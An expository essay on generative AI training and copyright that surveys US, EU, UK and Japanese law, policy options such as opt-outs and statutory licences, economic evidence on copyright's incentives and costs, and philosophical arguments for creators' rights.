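# Should copyright law be re-evaluated by its effect on society now that generative AI exists?

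## What copyright covers and how AI training runs into it

Copyright is the set of exclusive rights that the law gives to whoever makes a creative work, such as a novel, a photograph, a song or a computer program. The rights holder decides who may copy the work and on what terms. Generative AI is software that produces text, images, music or video on request. Developers train it by running a mathematical model over a very large collection of existing works, often billions of items, and adjusting the model's internal numbers until it can produce similar material. Much of the collection is under copyright, and developers have used a good deal of it without asking. Rights holders had reportedly started more than 70 lawsuits in the United States alone by March 2026, according to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The wider question is whether a law that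 began with printed books still does society more good than harm, now that software can draw on millions of works and produce substitutes for them.

### What the law protects

The first copyright statute, Britain's Statute of Anne of 1710, gave authors control over the printing of their books to encourage "learned men" to write "useful books". Later laws extended copyright to engravings, sculpture, film, sound recordings, broadcasts and software.

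In all these fields, copyright covers the expression in a work but not its facts, ideas or methods. A journalist owns the wording of a news article, but a rival may report the same facts in other words. In the UK government's example of a cartoon mouse, anyone may draw a mouse with ears, a tail and whiskers, but the artist owns the particular shapes of those features and the way they fit together. Copyright doesn't cover style either, so a painter may work in the manner of a living colleague as long as the new picture does not reproduce protected parts of an existing one.

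Under the Berne Convention, an 1886 treaty that nearly every country has joined, copyright arises when an author creates a work, without registration or any other formality. The United States does require owners of American works to register before they can sue. Protection commonly lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, as in the US, the EU, the UK and Japan, so a novel written at thirty by someone who dies at eighty stays in copyright for 120 years. As a result, almost every recent web page, amateur photograph and forum post that an AI developer might use has an owner, and most of those owners have never offered anyone a licence.

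Authors commonly transfer their rights to a publisher or label, so the creator of a work often doesn't own its copyright. A single pop song may also involve separate rights in the melody, lyrics, recording and performance.

Copyright gives the owner rights over particular acts. In US law these are reproducing the work, distributing it, performing or displaying it in public, and preparing derivative works such as translations and adaptations. Reproduction matters most for training, and EU law defines it very broadly, as "temporary or permanent reproduction by any means and in any form". Anyone who performs one of the reserved acts needs permission unless an exception applies, and many laws make exceptions for quotation, teaching or news reporting. Several treaties use a "three-step test" to limit the exceptions a country may make: an exception must cover only certain special cases, must not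 conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the rights holder's legitimate interests.

Copyright is also territorial. The law of the place where someone makes a copy governs that copy, so a developer can, within limits, choose which copyright law applies by choosing where to train.

### Where a developer makes copies

In *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, the American scholars Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann divide the making and use of generative AI into eight stages, beginning with the original works and their conversion into data, and find that copyright issues arise at every stage. The dispute over training mostly concerns the stages from collecting works to producing output.

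Collection of training data usually starts on the open web, where programs called crawlers visit and save pages. Common Crawl lets developers download the pages it has gathered. LAION publishes lists of links to images with captions, so each developer who uses a list has to download the images. Some material is licensed, as when Reddit agreed to let Google and OpenAI train on its users' posts. Some has come from pirate sites. The Pile, a combined dataset for training language models, included a collection of pirated books called Books3. Anyone who saves a page, picture or book makes a copy, whatever the source.

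Developers then turn the collected material into a dataset. They remove duplicates and unwanted material, convert formats, compress images, and split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words that the model handles as numbers. Each step can produce another copy, and deleting the dataset later does not undo the copying. The U.S. Copyright Office concluded in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) that assembling a dataset of protected works clearly involves the right of reproduction, and most of those who sent it comments agreed or did not dispute the point.

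During training itself, a language model receives text and predicts the next word. Software measures the error and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output, in the direction that would have reduced the error. This repeats across the whole dataset. The works pass through the computer's memory in batches, and whether these brief copies count legally depends on how long they last. US appeals courts have treated a program loaded into working memory as a copy, but not a television stream whose pieces each stayed in a buffer for no more than 1.2 seconds. The question may matter little, because the developer has already made longer-lasting copies to prepare for training.

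It is harder to say whether the finished weights are themselves a copy. Developers describe the weights as learned relationships between tokens. The advocacy group Public Knowledge pointed out to the Copyright Office that the image model Stable Diffusion takes up about 4 gigabytes, while the smallest version of the image collection it was trained on takes up roughly 80,000 gigabytes, so the model cannot contain every picture. It can still contain some of them. When prompted with "Ann Graham Lotz", a model returned an image nearly identical to a portrait in its training data. The Copyright Office reasoned that the portrait must exist in some form in the weights, much as a compressed image file stores a photograph as a list of coefficients.

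Two European courts have reached different results on different facts. A Munich court held that song lyrics in a model's output were evidence that OpenAI's model had memorised them. In London, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. The High Court found no evidence that the model contained Getty's works and held that the model was not an infringing copy. Under either approach, whether a model contains a copy depends on the model and the work, so general statements that AI models do or do not contain their training data settle very little.

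Copying can also occur when an AI system produces output. A chatbot makes a copy when it prints a substantial part of a protected text, as does an image generator when it redraws a protected character, but an output that shares only a subject or style with earlier works is not a copy. Many chatbots also search the web while composing an answer and copy the pages they find, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. This copying happens each time a user's question prompts a search, long after training has ended, and it raises separate legal questions.

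The copying that is easiest to prove happens during training, inside the developer's systems and out of public view. The output may compete with human work, but it often copies nothing that the law protects. Copyright gives owners a basis for challenging the training copy, so much of the argument about AI and creative work focuses on that copy, even when the underlying complaint is about competition.

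### How four legal systems treat the training copy

The United States has no statute written for AI training. Developers rely on fair use, a defence in section 107 of the Copyright Act that makes some unlicensed uses lawful. Judges decide case by case, weighing four factors together:

1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it gives the material a new purpose or character.
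2. The nature of the work. Copying a factual work is easier to defend than copying a highly creative one.
3. How much of the work the user took, and how important that part was. Training typically takes whole works.
4. The effect on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

Two US federal trial courts have ruled for developers of generative models, but the wider question remains unsettled. In *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law*, Stober and Dornis (2025) describe the US system as more flexible than the European one but much less predictable, because a developer may not learn whether its copying was lawful until years later.

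The European Union legislated in advance with its 2019 copyright directive, which contains two exceptions for text and data mining, defined as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital ..." to generate information such as patterns and trends. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions copy works to which they have lawful access for scientific research, and rights holders cannot opt out. Article 4 lets anyone do the same for any purpose, including commercial ones, but they may keep the copies only as long as the mining requires, and rights holders can opt out by reserving the right to mine a work. For online works the reservation must be machine-readable, and in practice it is often an entry in a site's robots.txt file, which tells crawlers what they may visit.

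Legislators did not have chatbots in mind when they passed Article 4 in 2019, and whether it covers them is disputed. Stober and Dornis argue that it does not. They say data mining extracts knowledge from works, whereas generative training approximates the statistical distribution of works to produce similar ones. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar took the opposite view in the first generative AI case to reach the EU's highest court. He accepted that training involves acts of reproduction but concluded that the mining exception generally permits them (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026).

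His opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule and may not decide the point at all. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release on the opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), Szpunar advised the court to declare the training questions inadmissible because there was no evidence that Google had trained on the articles of the claimant, the Hungarian web publisher Like Company. He wanted the ruling to focus on chatbot answers, and thought Google could infringe a press publisher's right if, for instance, an answer reused an article's form of expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needed the original.

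The United Kingdom is stricter. Section 29A of its copyright act, in force since 2014, permits data mining only for non-commercial research, by someone with lawful access, and with acknowledgement of the source where practicable. A separate exception covers temporary copies, but only if they are transient or incidental and have no independent economic significance. A company that wants to train a commercial model on protected works in Britain will therefore usually need licences. The UK government's impact assessment, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reported no known case of frontier model training in a UK data centre. If the High Court was right about Stability AI, models trained abroad can enter the country freely as long as they contain no infringing copies. Getty took that ruling to the Court of Appeal in 2026, as the law firm Pinsent Masons reported in *Why Getty's appeal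 won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. In March 2026 the government dropped its preference for a European-style opt-out exception, and it has left the law unchanged.

Japan's rule dates from 2018 and depends on the user's purpose. Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act permits the use of a work where the aim is not to enjoy, or let others enjoy, the thoughts or sentiments expressed in it, provided that the use does not unreasonably prejudice the owner's interests. Using a machine to analyse a million novels does not count as enjoying them in this sense. The article is not limited to research and gives owners no general right to opt out, so many regard it as one of the most permissive rules anywhere. However, official guidance narrows it. According to a UK government summary from March 2026, the exception does not cover generating material similar to protected works, using datasets sold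 expressly for information analysis, or using works behind technical restrictions such as robots.txt. Owners who block crawlers may therefore have something close to an opt-out.

### The policy options

Most proposals for changing these rules come down to four arrangements, which differ in whether the developer must ask and whether it must pay.

| Option | May a developer train without asking? | Is payment due? | Where it exists or is under discussion |
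|---|---|---|---|
| Exception | Yes | No | Japan, Singapore |
| Exception with opt-out | Yes, unless the rights holder has objected | Only under a licence for works whose owners objected | EU, for general mining |
| Licensing market (opt-in) | No | Yes, at whatever price the parties agree | UK, for commercial training |
| Statutory licence | Yes | Yes, at a rate fixed by law or a public body | Proposed in India |

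American fair use has no separate row in the table because its result depends on the court's ruling. Training that a court finds fair falls under an exception without payment; otherwise, the developer needs a licence.

An exception with opt-out has the least stable effects of the four, because they depend heavily on how many owners object. If few do, perhaps because small creators lack the time or the tools, it works much like a plain exception, but if most do, developers are back in a licensing market. The outcome also depends on whether an objection made after training has any effect, whether it covers one copy on one website or every copy anywhere, and whether an organisation can object on behalf of thousands of members.

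Under a statutory licence, copyright owners cannot refuse the use of their work but are entitled to payment. Under the proposal in India's December 2025 working paper, developers could train on any content they had lawfully accessed. A government agency would collect their payments and pass them to the collecting societies, which would pay the rights holders.

Governments switch between these options. Australia announced in October 2025 that it would not introduce a text and data mining exception. A year later, International Business Times UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026) reported a leaked plan for an exemption with an opt-out.

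### Law, purpose and reform

People who argue about these options are often answering different questions. One question is what the law permits now, which lawyers settle from statutes and rulings. Szpunar's opinion addresses that question, and someone can accept the opinion in full and still think Article 4 is a bad rule.

Judging whether copyright law serves its purpose requires evidence about which works people keep making, who can use them, what new tools appear, and what happens to creators' incomes. The answer also depends on how people define that purpose. The Statute of Anne aimed to encourage useful books, while some defenders of copyright hold that authors deserve control of their work even if the public doesn't benefit.

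Even if a copyright rule serves its purpose badly, changing it may not be worthwhile. The available replacements may be worse, or the burdens of switching may outweigh the improvement. Anyone proposing reform therefore needs to compare the current rule with a specific alternative and estimate those burdens.

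## What judging copyright by its net benefit means, and how the old rules score

Economists compare copyright rules by their net social benefit, also called total welfare, which is everything that users, firms and creators gain from creative works minus the real costs of producing the works and running the system. Money that passes from a reader to an author doesn't count as a cost, because the author gains exactly what the reader gives up. De Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Waldfogel (2024), in *Intellectual Property and Creative Machines*, suggest adding up the gains to consumers and producers over all future years and discounting the later ones, so that a benefit in fifty years counts for less than the same benefit now. Lutes (2025), in *Identifying the Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Copyright Policy*, a volume by economists for the U.S. Copyright Office, notes that wider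 access today can lead to more works later, because people build new works on old ones. People who defend copyright as something authors deserve reject this measure altogether.

The size of the creative industries doesn't measure the net benefit of copyright, although campaigners often present it as copyright's benefit. In a 1959 study for a US Senate subcommittee, William Blaisdell of the Copyright Office estimated that industries relying on copyright had contributed $6.1 billion to a national income of $299.7 billion in 1954. In *Reflections on the Use and Misuse of Economic Analysis in Copyright*, the law professor Lunney (2026) objects that Blaisdell credited copyright with the industries' whole output, including works people would have made without it, and ignored what the same workers and capital would have produced elsewhere. The same objection applies to measuring the benefit of generative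 AI by the revenue of AI companies.

### The trade-off between incentives and access

A book takes months to write but costs almost nothing to copy. Reading a book doesn't use it up, so once it exists, society gains most when everyone who values it at all can read it. But if anyone may sell copies, competition drives the price down to the cost of copying, and the author can't recover the cost of writing. London's printers and booksellers made this argument as early as 1586, when they warned in a petition that without exclusive privileges "no books at all should be printed".

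Copyright lets the owner charge more than the cost of a copy. The higher price pays for new works, but it also turns away readers who would have paid the cost of copying but not the owner's price. Economists call this the incentive-access trade-off. The historian Thomas Macaulay described it to the House of Commons in 1841, in a speech against a longer copyright term. He accepted monopoly as the least objectionable way to pay authors, but added that "the evil ought not to last a day longer than is necessary".

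Later writers asked how much monopoly authors need. In a 1934 article on copyright in books, the British economist Arnold Plant noted that nineteenth-century English authors had earned good money from American publishers even though American law gave them no protection, because publishers would pay to be first with a new book. In *The Uneasy Case for Copyright* (1970), Stephen Breyer, then a Harvard law professor and later a Supreme Court justice, considered other ways to recover the investment in a book, such as the original publisher threatening to undercut any copier with a cheap "fighting edition". Breyer found the case for copyright in books weak but did not propose abolishing it. In 1989 William Landes and Richard Posner restated the trade-off in formal economic terms and called striking the right balance "the central problem in copyright law".

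Lunney points out that the gains and losses fall on different works, though that wording can suggest that they fall on the same book. Stronger copyright does good by encouraging works that people would not otherwise have made, and does harm by raising the price of works that would have existed anyway.

### A book with a hundred readers

Suppose a book costs £200 to write and nothing to copy. A hundred people might read it, and the amounts they would pay run evenly from £0 to £10. If the owner charges £5, the fifty people who value the book at more than that buy it, and revenue is £250, the most any single price could bring in. The buyers value the book at £7.50 on average, so each gains an average of £2.50. Their total gain of £125 is the consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have paid and what they do pay. The other fifty people value the book at £2.50 on average and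 go without it, although supplying them would cost nothing. The £125 of value they miss out on is the deadweight loss.

| | Nobody writes the book | Book exists, copies are free | Book exists, price is £5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers' surplus | £0 | £500 | £125 |
| Author's revenue | £0 | £0 | £250 |
| Cost of writing | £0 | −£200 | −£200 |
| Net social benefit | £0 | £300 | £175 |

If nobody would write the book without copyright, copyright adds £175. If the author would write it anyway, for pleasure or because a university pays a salary, copyright costs £125. Across many such books, copyright has a net benefit only if more than 125/300 of them, or about 42 per cent, would not be written without it. This is the same as saying that copyright must raise the number of books by more than 71 per cent (125/175), which is easier for historians to check because they can count books more easily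 than they can determine authors' motives.

The threshold falls steeply if the owner has less than full monopoly power. An author who needs to recover only £200 can do so by charging £2.76. About 72 people then buy the book, the deadweight loss drops to £38, and the net benefit rises to £262. This weaker copyright is worth having once about 13 per cent of books depend on it. Most of the harm comes from the last part of the price, because each further increase turns away readers who value the book more. This is why Macaulay's limit matters so much.

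No law can fit the price to each book, and real markets are far more unequal than the one in this example. The top tenth of albums accounts for more than 98 per cent of album sales. Lunney compares a song on the edge of profitability, with 15,000 streams, to a hit with a billion. A rule that earns the smaller song one more dollar also earns the hit about $66,667 more, which its makers did not need in order to record it. So counting the works that depend on copyright is not enough. If most of them have small audiences, there must be very many of them to make up for the access to hits that listeners lose.

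The cost of getting permission can cause deadweight loss, just as the price can. If finding the owner and agreeing terms costs £20 and the use is worth £15, the use never happens, even if the owner would have given permission for free.

### What happened when copyright arrived, or weakened

Nobody can directly observe which works depend on copyright, so researchers study cases where the law or the technology of copying changed for some works but not for similar ones.

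During Napoleon's campaigns in Italy, some states adopted copyright and others didn't, depending on when his armies won there. That timing had little to do with how well local opera was doing. Giorcelli and Moser's *Copyrights and Creativity* (2020) compared changes in opera production in the two groups. Composers wrote significantly more new operas in the states with copyright. The operas were also better, judged both by their immediate success and by how long they lasted.

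Lunney doubts that this applies to other fields, since a rival who copies an opera's score still has to hire singers, rehearse an orchestra and find a theatre. The doubt is fair if copyright helped composers by keeping out cheap copies. It is weaker if composers gained by charging for later productions in other theatres, because the operas would then be evidence that creators respond to a right to be paid.

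The Indian film industry offers weaker support. Rahul Telang and Joel Waldfogel studied Bollywood from 1985, when video recorders made unauthorised copying easy, to 2000, when enforcement improved. They found signs that effective copyright meant more new films. But Lunney notes that around 2000 investors were building multiplex cinemas beside new shopping malls, and they needed films to draw in shoppers whether or not copyright was effective.

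Evidence from recorded music suggests the opposite. From about 2000, file sharing let listeners copy songs free, and record sales fell sharply. About six studies, some by Lunney, found no evidence that musicians made less music as a result, and some found that both quantity and quality rose. Concerts did not make up for the lost income, since concert revenue grew by $2.8 billion between 1999 and 2013 while sales revenue fell by $13 billion. Listeners gained a great deal. Lunney estimates that they made over twelve billion unauthorised copies in 2013, compared with one billion albums sold in the peak year of 1999. Lunney concludes that society would be better off with less copyright than it has now.

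The music studies have a weakness that matters for AI. They don't show how much music people would have made if revenue had collapsed while costs stayed the same, because the technology that made copying free also made recording cheap. Bringing an album to market had traditionally cost roughly a million dollars, according to de Rassenfosse and colleagues, but musicians could now record with inexpensive software and distribute through iTunes. Fewer songs needed copyright because each song cost less to make.

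### What longer terms did

Most changes to copyright since the first statutes have extended or widened existing rights. A longer term adds little incentive because the extra money arrives so late. At 5 per cent interest, a pound received 75 years after publication is worth about 2.6 pence today. Extending a term from 75 to 95 years, as the United States did for older works in 1998, raises the present value of a steady income by about 1.6 per cent, and by less for an ordinary book whose sales fade. Seventeen economists, five of them Nobel laureates, put this argument to the US Supreme Court in *Eldred v. Ashcroft*, an unsuccessful challenge to the 1998 extension. *Seventeen Famous Economists Weigh in on Copyright* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 2004) later examined their argument. The extension also covered books that already existed, and it could not have added any incentive to write those.

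A rise of 1.6 per cent might still lead to new works if a great many authors were close to writing them. Giorcelli and Moser's study of operas suggests otherwise, as it found no benefit from extending copyright beyond the composer's life.

The cost to readers is easier to see, at least in nineteenth-century Britain. The Copyright Act of 1814 lengthened protection more for books by dead authors than for books by living ones, which Parliament had not intended. Li, MacGarvie and Moser (2018), in *Dead poets' property*, used this difference to isolate the effect of the copyright term and found that doubling it was associated with a price rise of roughly 50 per cent. Publishers with longer protection could start with an expensive edition and wait longer before selling to poorer readers. The effect may not be the same size in today's book market because the main customers then were commercial lending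 libraries, as Liebowitz (2023) points out in *Have We Misunderstood Copyright's Consequences?*.

The 1998 extension kept American books from 1923 under copyright for another twenty years, while anyone could print those from 1922. Researchers have used this cut-off to study copyright's effect on modern books. Reimers (2019), in *Copyright and Generic Entry in Book Publishing*, compared the ten bestselling novels of each year from 1910 to 1936. The protected titles had 26 fewer editions in 2013, and the price gap was about 27 per cent, according to the American Economic Association's *Lengthy copyrights and orphaned books* (2019). Reimers estimated that readers would gain a couple of million dollars a year from each year cut from the term, and that the extension cost readers significantly more than it earned for copyright holders, not counting any effect on new writing.

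Liebowitz disputes both the data and the conclusion. Many of the editions in publishers' catalogues exist only as files, to be printed if someone orders a copy. Of 774 listed editions in Liebowitz's own sample of old bestsellers, 480 sold no copies in 2004 and 311 sold none in thirteen years. Using actual sales, Liebowitz found that copyrighted titles sold almost four times as many copies as public-domain titles, even though they cost more, by an average close to an ordinary author's royalty. Liebowitz attributes this to marketing. A publisher with exclusive rights collects the whole return from promoting a book, whereas a publisher of a public-domain title shares it with everyone else who prints one. If so, in the example of the hundred readers, copyright would add readers who would otherwise never have heard of the book, and the usual deadweight calculation would overstate the harm. But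 the copyrighted titles are also newer, so the size of their advantage depends on how well the comparison separates the effect of copyright from that of age.

*Copyright and Generic Entry in Book Publishing: Comment* also challenges Reimers's result, and more directly. It reruns her model with corrected sales and download figures and finds that copyright raises welfare. The price difference among new copies becomes small and statistically insignificant.

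The two sides may partly be describing different books. Reimers estimates that most of the gain from shorter terms comes from orphan works, which stay out of print because nobody can trace their owners, and that owners of blockbusters gain more from long protection than readers lose. Liebowitz's argument about marketing applies to titles that somebody still owns and wants to sell. If copyright lapsed unless the owner renewed it, orphan works would enter the public domain and blockbusters would stay protected. Liebowitz regards indefinitely renewable copyright as a serious candidate for the best policy. The sums are modest either way. In an earlier article, Liebowitz (2009) calculated that the deadweight loss from copyright in books was small in absolute terms.

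Introducing copyright raised output in opera and possibly in film. Lengthening it raised prices in 1814, and none of these cases clearly shows that it led to more works. Liebowitz's sales data weaken the claim that longer terms harm readers of modern books.

Rufus Pollock, a British economist, tried to calculate the best length for copyright protection. That is the term at which the extra works encouraged by one more year of protection are worth just as much as the access lost in that year to all the works still in demand. Early years of protection do well on this test because they bring in most of a work's earnings, but later years add little for creators and still keep readers out. Using data on books and recordings, Pollock estimated in a 2009 paper that the best term was about 15 years, with a statistical range extending up to 38. Present law protects a novel for 120 years if its author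 writes it at thirty and dies at eighty. Pollock's estimate assumes that protection reduces access, so if Liebowitz is right about marketing, the best term for some works is longer, though it would have to be much longer to justify present law on these grounds.

### When old works are the raw material for new ones

Copyright also raises costs for people who use existing works to make new ones, and their situation is the closest to AI training of those studied. In 1942 the US government seized German-owned copyrights and gave American publishers six-month licences to reprint German science books. The average price fell by 25 per cent, and the price of the Beilstein handbook of chemistry, a large reference work, fell from $2,000 to $400, according to the NBER's *Confiscation of German Copyrights Boosted US Math and Science* (2018).

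Biasi and Moser (2018), in *Effects of Copyrights on Science*, tracked citations to these chemistry and mathematics books. They compared authors writing in English, most of whom worked in the United States and could buy the cheap reprints, with authors writing in other languages. They made the same comparison for Swiss books, which the programme didn't cover because Switzerland was neutral. Relative to both comparison groups, English-language citations rose by 67 per cent. The base was low, so by the figures in the American Economic Association's *Increasing access to knowledge* (2021), the increase was 0.202 citations per book a year, or about one extra citation every five years.

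Biasi and Moser used library catalogues and lending cards to trace how this happened. Less wealthy institutions bought books they could not afford before, and scientists within 25 miles of a copy increased their citations of the books more than those farther away. Mathematicians, who need little besides books, responded more strongly than chemists, who also need laboratories. The number of American patents drawing on the books rose by 15 per cent.

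Copyright has a similar effect on reuse on the internet. In a 2018 article, Abhishek Nagaraj studied *Baseball Digest*, an American magazine that Google had scanned in full. Only the issues from before 1964 were out of copyright. Wikipedia editors drew much more on those issues, mainly for photographs, and the pages that copyright affected got about 20 per cent less traffic. Copyright reduced the reuse of text less than the reuse of pictures because editors could still put facts from the protected issues in their own words.

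### From human readers to machines

People who favour free training can point out that cheaper access to existing works led scientists and Wikipedia editors to produce more, and that AI developers also want works as material for something new. Lutes suggests that AI will probably act through many of the same channels as photography, streaming and file sharing, and may differ only in the size of its effects.

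But a model trained on handbooks can answer the questions people used to buy them for, whereas a chemist who cites a handbook doesn't produce a rival to it. De Rassenfosse and colleagues give the example of a model that learns from a newspaper's articles and expresses their content in other words, drawing readers away from the newspaper. In the example of the book with a hundred readers, if half the readers at every level of interest turn to a substitute, the most the author can earn is £125, so a book that costs £200 to write no longer gets written. A stronger right against copies of the book would not help, because the substitute copies none of its text.

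AI also makes writing cheaper, which has the opposite effect. If it halves the cost of the book to £100 and the author keeps all the readers, a price of £1.13 covers the cost and the deadweight loss shrinks to about £6. If the author loses half the readers but also saves half the cost, revenue of £125 still covers the £100 and the book survives. De Rassenfosse and colleagues therefore think that diverted revenue would call for stronger effective protection, while cheaper creation would call for less. Diverted revenue and cheaper creation also coincided in the file-sharing era, and music output held up. That doesn't show the same will happen with AI, because file sharing spread existing songs and did not compose competing ones.

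Competition from new works can bring gains as well as losses. The legal scholar Yoo argues that close substitutes widen access, because readers who can't afford one work can choose another. Abramowicz (2012) stresses that in an already crowded market, another similar work may add very little. A machine translation of a manual that nobody would have paid to translate is nearly all gain, but one more stock photograph of two people shaking hands, added to thousands like it, mostly moves money from one seller to another. How much AI output is like the translation and how much is like the photograph has to be worked out field by field, and the studies of opera and wartime chemistry don't help with that.

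The 1942 seizure covered books that German scientists had already written, so it could not have deterred them from writing those books. But AI developers want new works as well as existing ones. Peukert (2025), in *The economics of copyright and AI*, an analysis for the European Parliament, argues that the economic case for paying creators rests on the continuing flow of new works, since paying for old works can't cause them to be created. Peukert also cites evidence that creators cut their output after learning that developers train on their work. A standing permission to train affects what people expect when they decide whether to write another book, and a wartime emergency measure probably affected those expectations much less.

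Getting permission is harder for a developer than it was for a library. A library that wanted the chemistry handbook dealt with one publisher, while a developer may need the agreement of millions of owners. De Rassenfosse and colleagues warn that the cost of reaching them all could be prohibitive, even though the copying costs almost nothing. This is the problem of the £15 use that needs a £20 negotiation, repeated across a whole collection. None of the studies of prices and terms measures this obstacle. The closest evidence comes from the Wikipedia editors, who left protected photographs alone.

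Which evidence applies depends on the age of the works. Letting developers train freely on books thirty or forty years old would be much like shortening the copyright term, and studies of terms suggest that this would reduce the incentive to write only slightly. But if the output of models trained on new works captures most of what those works would have earned in their first years, their creators would be closer to the Italian composers who worked without copyright. Composers who had copyright wrote more and better operas.

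## Reasons to keep creators' rights whatever their net benefit

Someone can accept every figure in the economic account of copyright and still think creators' rights don't depend on those figures. If a novelist owns a novel as a potter owns a pot, readers aren't entitled to copy it just because they would gain from free copies, any more than a neighbour is entitled to take the pot because they need it more. Defenders of this view appeal to the author's labour and personality, to consent and to fair return. These arguments support different rights, some of which have little to do with AI training.

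### Labour

The English philosopher John Locke built the best-known argument in 1689, to explain how people come to own land and crops. Applied to books, it runs as follows:

1. Each person owns their own body, and therefore the work they do with it.
2. Someone who works on a thing that nobody owns mixes that work with the thing.
3. Nobody else can then take the thing without taking the work, so it belongs to the worker, provided that "enough and as good" remains for others.
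4. An author makes a book by working on words and ideas that nobody owns, so the book belongs to the author.

Step 3 is plausible for apples because taking an apple leaves the picker without it, but copying a poem leaves the poet with the poem. In *Faith-Based Intellectual Property*, the Stanford law professor Lemley (2015) accepts that Locke owns the apple he picked, but denies that picking it gives him a right to stop other people from picking apples, which is the kind of right a copyright gives. Defenders can reply that a copier takes the poet's sales. But the poet has exclusive sales only where the law forbids copying, so those sales can't be the reason for the law.

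It is also unclear how much a person comes to own by working on something. Robert Nozick, an American philosopher sympathetic to Locke, asked in 1974 whether someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea thereby owns the sea. It is similarly unclear what share, if any, a novelist owns of a model trained on her work and millions of other books.

Copyright law doesn't follow labour closely either. In 1991 the US Supreme Court refused to protect a telephone directory, despite the work of compiling it, while a bystander's film of President Kennedy's assassination carried a valuable copyright. Locke never applied his theory to books. In a memorandum of the 1690s he attacked monopolies over ancient authors but thought a limit of fifty or seventy years reasonable for living ones, so Lemley slightly overstates the case when he reports that Locke wrote about intellectual property only to condemn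 it. Thomas Jefferson was more sceptical. In a letter that James Boyle discusses in *Thomas Jefferson Writes a Letter*, Jefferson called stable ownership of any kind "a gift of social law" and thought it would be strange to grant inventors a natural right when nobody has one even to an acre of land.

### Personality

Continental European law draws on a different idea, which writers often trace to Kant and Hegel. On this view, a poem or painting expresses its maker's self, and because people have a lasting claim over how others present them to the world, an artist keeps some say over a work even after selling it. Article 6bis of the Berne Convention, added in 1928, gives authors the right to claim authorship of their work and to object to a distortion or mutilation that would harm their honour or reputation. Authors keep these "moral rights" after transferring the economic ones. In France,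 moral rights last for ever and authors cannot sell them.

An author's personal connection to a work doesn't obviously justify control over every use of it. Lemley accepts that he has a connection to the words he writes, and that it might support rights to credit and to the integrity of the work. But those rights are a small part of copyright, and a fan who writes new stories about a novelist's characters may feel just as close to the characters as the novelist does. The argument also gives little support to copyright for the author of a washing-machine manual, and none for a record label that bought the rights to a song.

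Training on a book doesn't alter it or put someone else's name on it. A poet has a stronger complaint under article 6bis of the Berne Convention when a chatbot prints a poem without credit, or prints a garbled version under the poet's name. A developer could fix both problems without asking anyone's permission to train.

### Consent and fair return

Many creators don't want AI trained on their work, even if they are credited and paid. They believe the owner of a work has the right to decide who may use it. Training is a use, and most owners never agreed to it. On this view, it wrongs them even if they lose no money, much as a stranger who enters an empty house without permission wrongs its owner even if he breaks nothing.

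But copyright has never let owners decide on every use. Readers lend books, resell them, review them and learn from them without asking. A lack of consent matters only where the owner already has a right over the act, so the argument from consent needs some other ground for that right. In *From Authors to Copiers*, the legal philosopher Waldron (1993) finds the same circularity in Locke's complaint about a man who wants "the benefits of another's Pains, which he had no right to", since whether the man has a right to them is the point in dispute. Existing law reserves copying to the owner, but that doesn't show what the law ought to be. Anyone who takes consent seriously should also worry about licences that publishers and platforms sell without asking the people who wrote the material.

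The argument from fair return is that anyone who profits from using another person's work owes that person a share. Developers have profited from creators' work and paid few of them, so on this view they owe money to the others. A statutory licence would satisfy this argument but not the argument from consent, because owners could not refuse. The UK government adopted a similar principle in March 2026, when it made it a condition of any reform that rights holders can be "fairly rewarded for the economic value their work creates". Economists who care only about total welfare do not have this reason to pay for works that already exist.

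Waldron thinks that claims about what authors deserve often rest on a mistake. Lawmakers offer authors a benefit to encourage writing, people start to call it a reward, and because rewards usually go to the deserving, they conclude that authors deserve it. If free first-class flights persuaded senators to visit their home states more often, the flights might be a sensible incentive, but nobody would infer that senators morally deserve them. Waldron also cites the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that market prices indicate what is worth doing next and do not measure merit.

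People can profit from others' efforts without owing them anything, as a café does when a popular theatre opens next door. AI developers are in a different position because they sought out the works and could not have built their models without them. It is harder to determine how much they owe. Removing any one novel from the training data would leave a model about as good, while removing all of them would make it much worse at writing fiction. Fair return therefore makes a better case for paying creators as a group than for paying each according to what their book contributed.

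### The freedom that copyright takes from others

Waldron asks how copyright looks to the person it restrains. An owner's right to exclude places a duty on everyone else, which the state enforces. Disney used its copyright to stop a group of underground cartoonists from drawing Mickey Mouse as a member of a drug-taking counterculture. This limited what they could do with their own pens and paper.

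John Stuart Mill argued that keeping people away from things that others have made is "no hardship to any one", because without the producer they would have had nothing. Waldron replies with the example of a man who has calmly accepted that he will die of an incurable disease. Someone then invents a cure, shares it with friends and withholds it from him because of his politics. He would have had no cure without the inventor either, but he now spends his last months in bitterness, and Mill's argument gives no reason to ignore that.

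Copying also differs from taking land or apples because it leaves the owner free to use what was copied. Any number of people can use the same paragraph at once. The copier may reduce the author's income, but Waldron denies that this makes the author less free. Someone who can't sell fresh water in rainy Scotland could make money if the government banned everyone else from using water without a licence. Without the ban, the would-be seller is poorer but just as free.

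None of this proves copyright unjust. Waldron accepts that the people it restrains may also benefit from the works it encourages. But he shows that its defenders have to justify the duties it imposes on other people as well as the author's right, and can't start by calling the copier a thief. His argument is strongest for cartoonists, critics and ordinary readers. A company that wants to train a commercial model loses much less of what makes freedom valuable when copyright restrains it, though some of its users may have a more personal interest in what the model lets them do.

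### Lemley, Merges and the place of evidence

Lemley wrote his essay partly to argue against Robert Merges, a Berkeley law professor who had spent decades studying the economics of patents. In a 2011 book, Merges admitted that he could not show with data that the present system makes people better off, but wrote that "my faith in the necessity and importance of IP law has only grown". He concluded that creators have rights that social usefulness alone cannot override.

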